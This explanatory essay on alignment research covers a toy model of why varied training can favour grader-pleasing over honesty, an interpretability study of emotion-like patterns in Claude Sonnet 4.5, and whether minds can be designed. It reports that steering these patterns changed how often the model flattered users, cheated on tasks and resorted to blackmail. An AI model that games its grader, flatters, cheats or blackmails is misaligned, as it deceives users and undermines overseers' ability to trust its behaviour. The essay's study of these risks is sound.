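Training on many kinds of task can favor a general strategy over a narrow one, even if the general strategy starts out much weaker. Suppose training consists of 1,000 steps, and each step makes a strategy that succeeds 1 percent stronger. If the steps are divided equally among 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is strengthened 10 times and becomes about 1.1 times as strong. A habit of working out what the grader wants is strengthened at all 1,000 steps and becomes about 21,000 times as strong.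 Even if the habit began 10,000 times weaker than the trick, it would finish nearly twice as strong. With only one kind of task, both would grow equally and the trick would remain 10,000 times stronger. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model, reaches the same conclusion.

This complicates the advice from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that varied situations made good behaviour carry over better. Variety favours any strategy that works in all the situations, and both "be honest" and "please the grader" may do so. More variety helps developers get the aim they want only if the two strategies score differently in some of the situations.

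### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Training can also produce emotion-like mechanisms that nobody designed. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such mechanisms in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and for each one had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion.

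As a network processes a story, its activity at each layer is a list of numbers. To find the pattern for an emotion such as fear, the researchers averaged these lists over all the stories about fear and subtracted the average over the stories about all the emotions. If the fear stories averaged (5, 2, 9) and the whole collection averaged (4, 2, 3), the pattern for fear would be (1, 0, 6), though the real lists are much longer. They also removed patterns that were common in unemotional text.

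The resulting patterns also appeared in the right places in text the model had not written. They depended on meaning, not just on emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller for a bad back, the patterns changed with the dose, though the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

The researchers next tested whether the patterns affect what the model chooses. They asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then turned its answers into ratings like those of chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that set off the "blissful" pattern tended to score high, and those with the "hostile" pattern tended to score low.

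This might have been a coincidence, so for half of the activities, the researchers added the patterns to the model's internal activity while it read each description. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, the model would choose an activity it had previously chosen half the time about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 percent with "hostile" added. The patterns also affected how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks and resorted to blackmail.

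On this evidence, the patterns are emotion-like mechanisms, since they change choices without explicit reasoning from goals. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this does not mean the model feels anything. They also found no lasting mood in its activity. Each pattern reflects the emotion that matters at one point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, a character or the assistant, and the network can draw on earlier points when needed. They add that the same method would find patterns for hunger or soreness, states a language model has even less reason to have.

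### Inherited from text or useful in themselves

The most obvious explanation is that the model learned about emotions because people write about them. A frustrated customer and a satisfied one write different emails, so a network that tracks frustration predicts emails better. Developers then train the network to write the part of one character, a helpful assistant. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that before this stage a model has no personality of its own and imitates the author of whatever text it receives. The network uses what it has learned about people, including their emotions, to play the character in situations the developers never described.

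Sofroniew and colleagues think later training may also have adapted the emotion-like patterns to guide the assistant's actions, as emotions help guide people's. For instance, concern for a distressed user might lead the model to answer more carefully without having to reason about why.

The inheritance explanation has better support so far. It explains why the patterns correspond to human emotions, including ones that don't help the assistant, and why they influence behaviour in human ways. The steering experiments show that the patterns have effects, but those effects need not be useful. Researchers could test for usefulness by weakening a pattern and seeing whether the model performs worse, or by checking whether training with reward strengthened the patterns that help.

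Either way, these findings are weak evidence about whether every mind needs emotions, because a network trained on human writing would learn about emotions even if they were useless to it. A better test would be a general system trained without human text, but nobody has built one. AlphaGo Zero learned without human text, and its makers gave it a value function but nothing resembling fear or pride. However, it only had to play Go and never had to decide which of several emergencies to deal with first.

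### Whether a designed mind was ever realistic

Yudkowsky's hope for an AI "built using deep insight" looks more attractive after experiments like these. People should know a machine's goals before they give it a lot of power, and they can't infer those goals from good behaviour if a model whose goal is to please its grader behaves just as well. In a designed mind, somebody would know what each part was for and could check it.

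Supporters of this view can also point to order inside trained networks. Nanda's team found that a small network had learned to add using trigonometry. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises a much broader claim by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who examined an open language model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata judged that about 90 percent of its neurons had one main function and that only 2 to 4 percent looked like arbitrary mixtures. If he is right, researchers may eventually understand networks well enough to write cleaner versions of their parts.

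The best opposing argument is that most of what a mind needs to know cannot be simplified. A vending machine can be simple because customers find the right coins and type a code, whereas a shopkeeper has to cope with people who mumble, point at the wrong shelf or want "the blue one from last time". Most situations are more like the shopkeeper's. People cannot write down how they recognise a milk carton in a strange fridge, and a complete description might be as long as the part of a network that does it. On this view, the learning algorithm is the compact, understandable theory of intelligence, and taking the brain apart would reveal more networks full of learned detail.

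Experience supports this argument but doesn't prove it. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda and seven colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams changed priorities because they had urgent problems to solve, so their decisions don't show that full understanding is impossible.

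A huge amount of detail does not always prevent understanding. Programmers can maintain software with millions of lines of code because they know its main structure and look up the rest when they need it. If minds are too complicated to understand, that would be a reason to worry about building powerful ones, whatever it implied about the alternatives.

The plan of 2001 and 2002 would have had part of this difficulty too, because the AI was to learn its own concepts. Its makers would have had the advantage of knowing where its goals were and how they led to actions. But the concepts that gave "help people" its meaning might have been as hard to interpret as a language model's.
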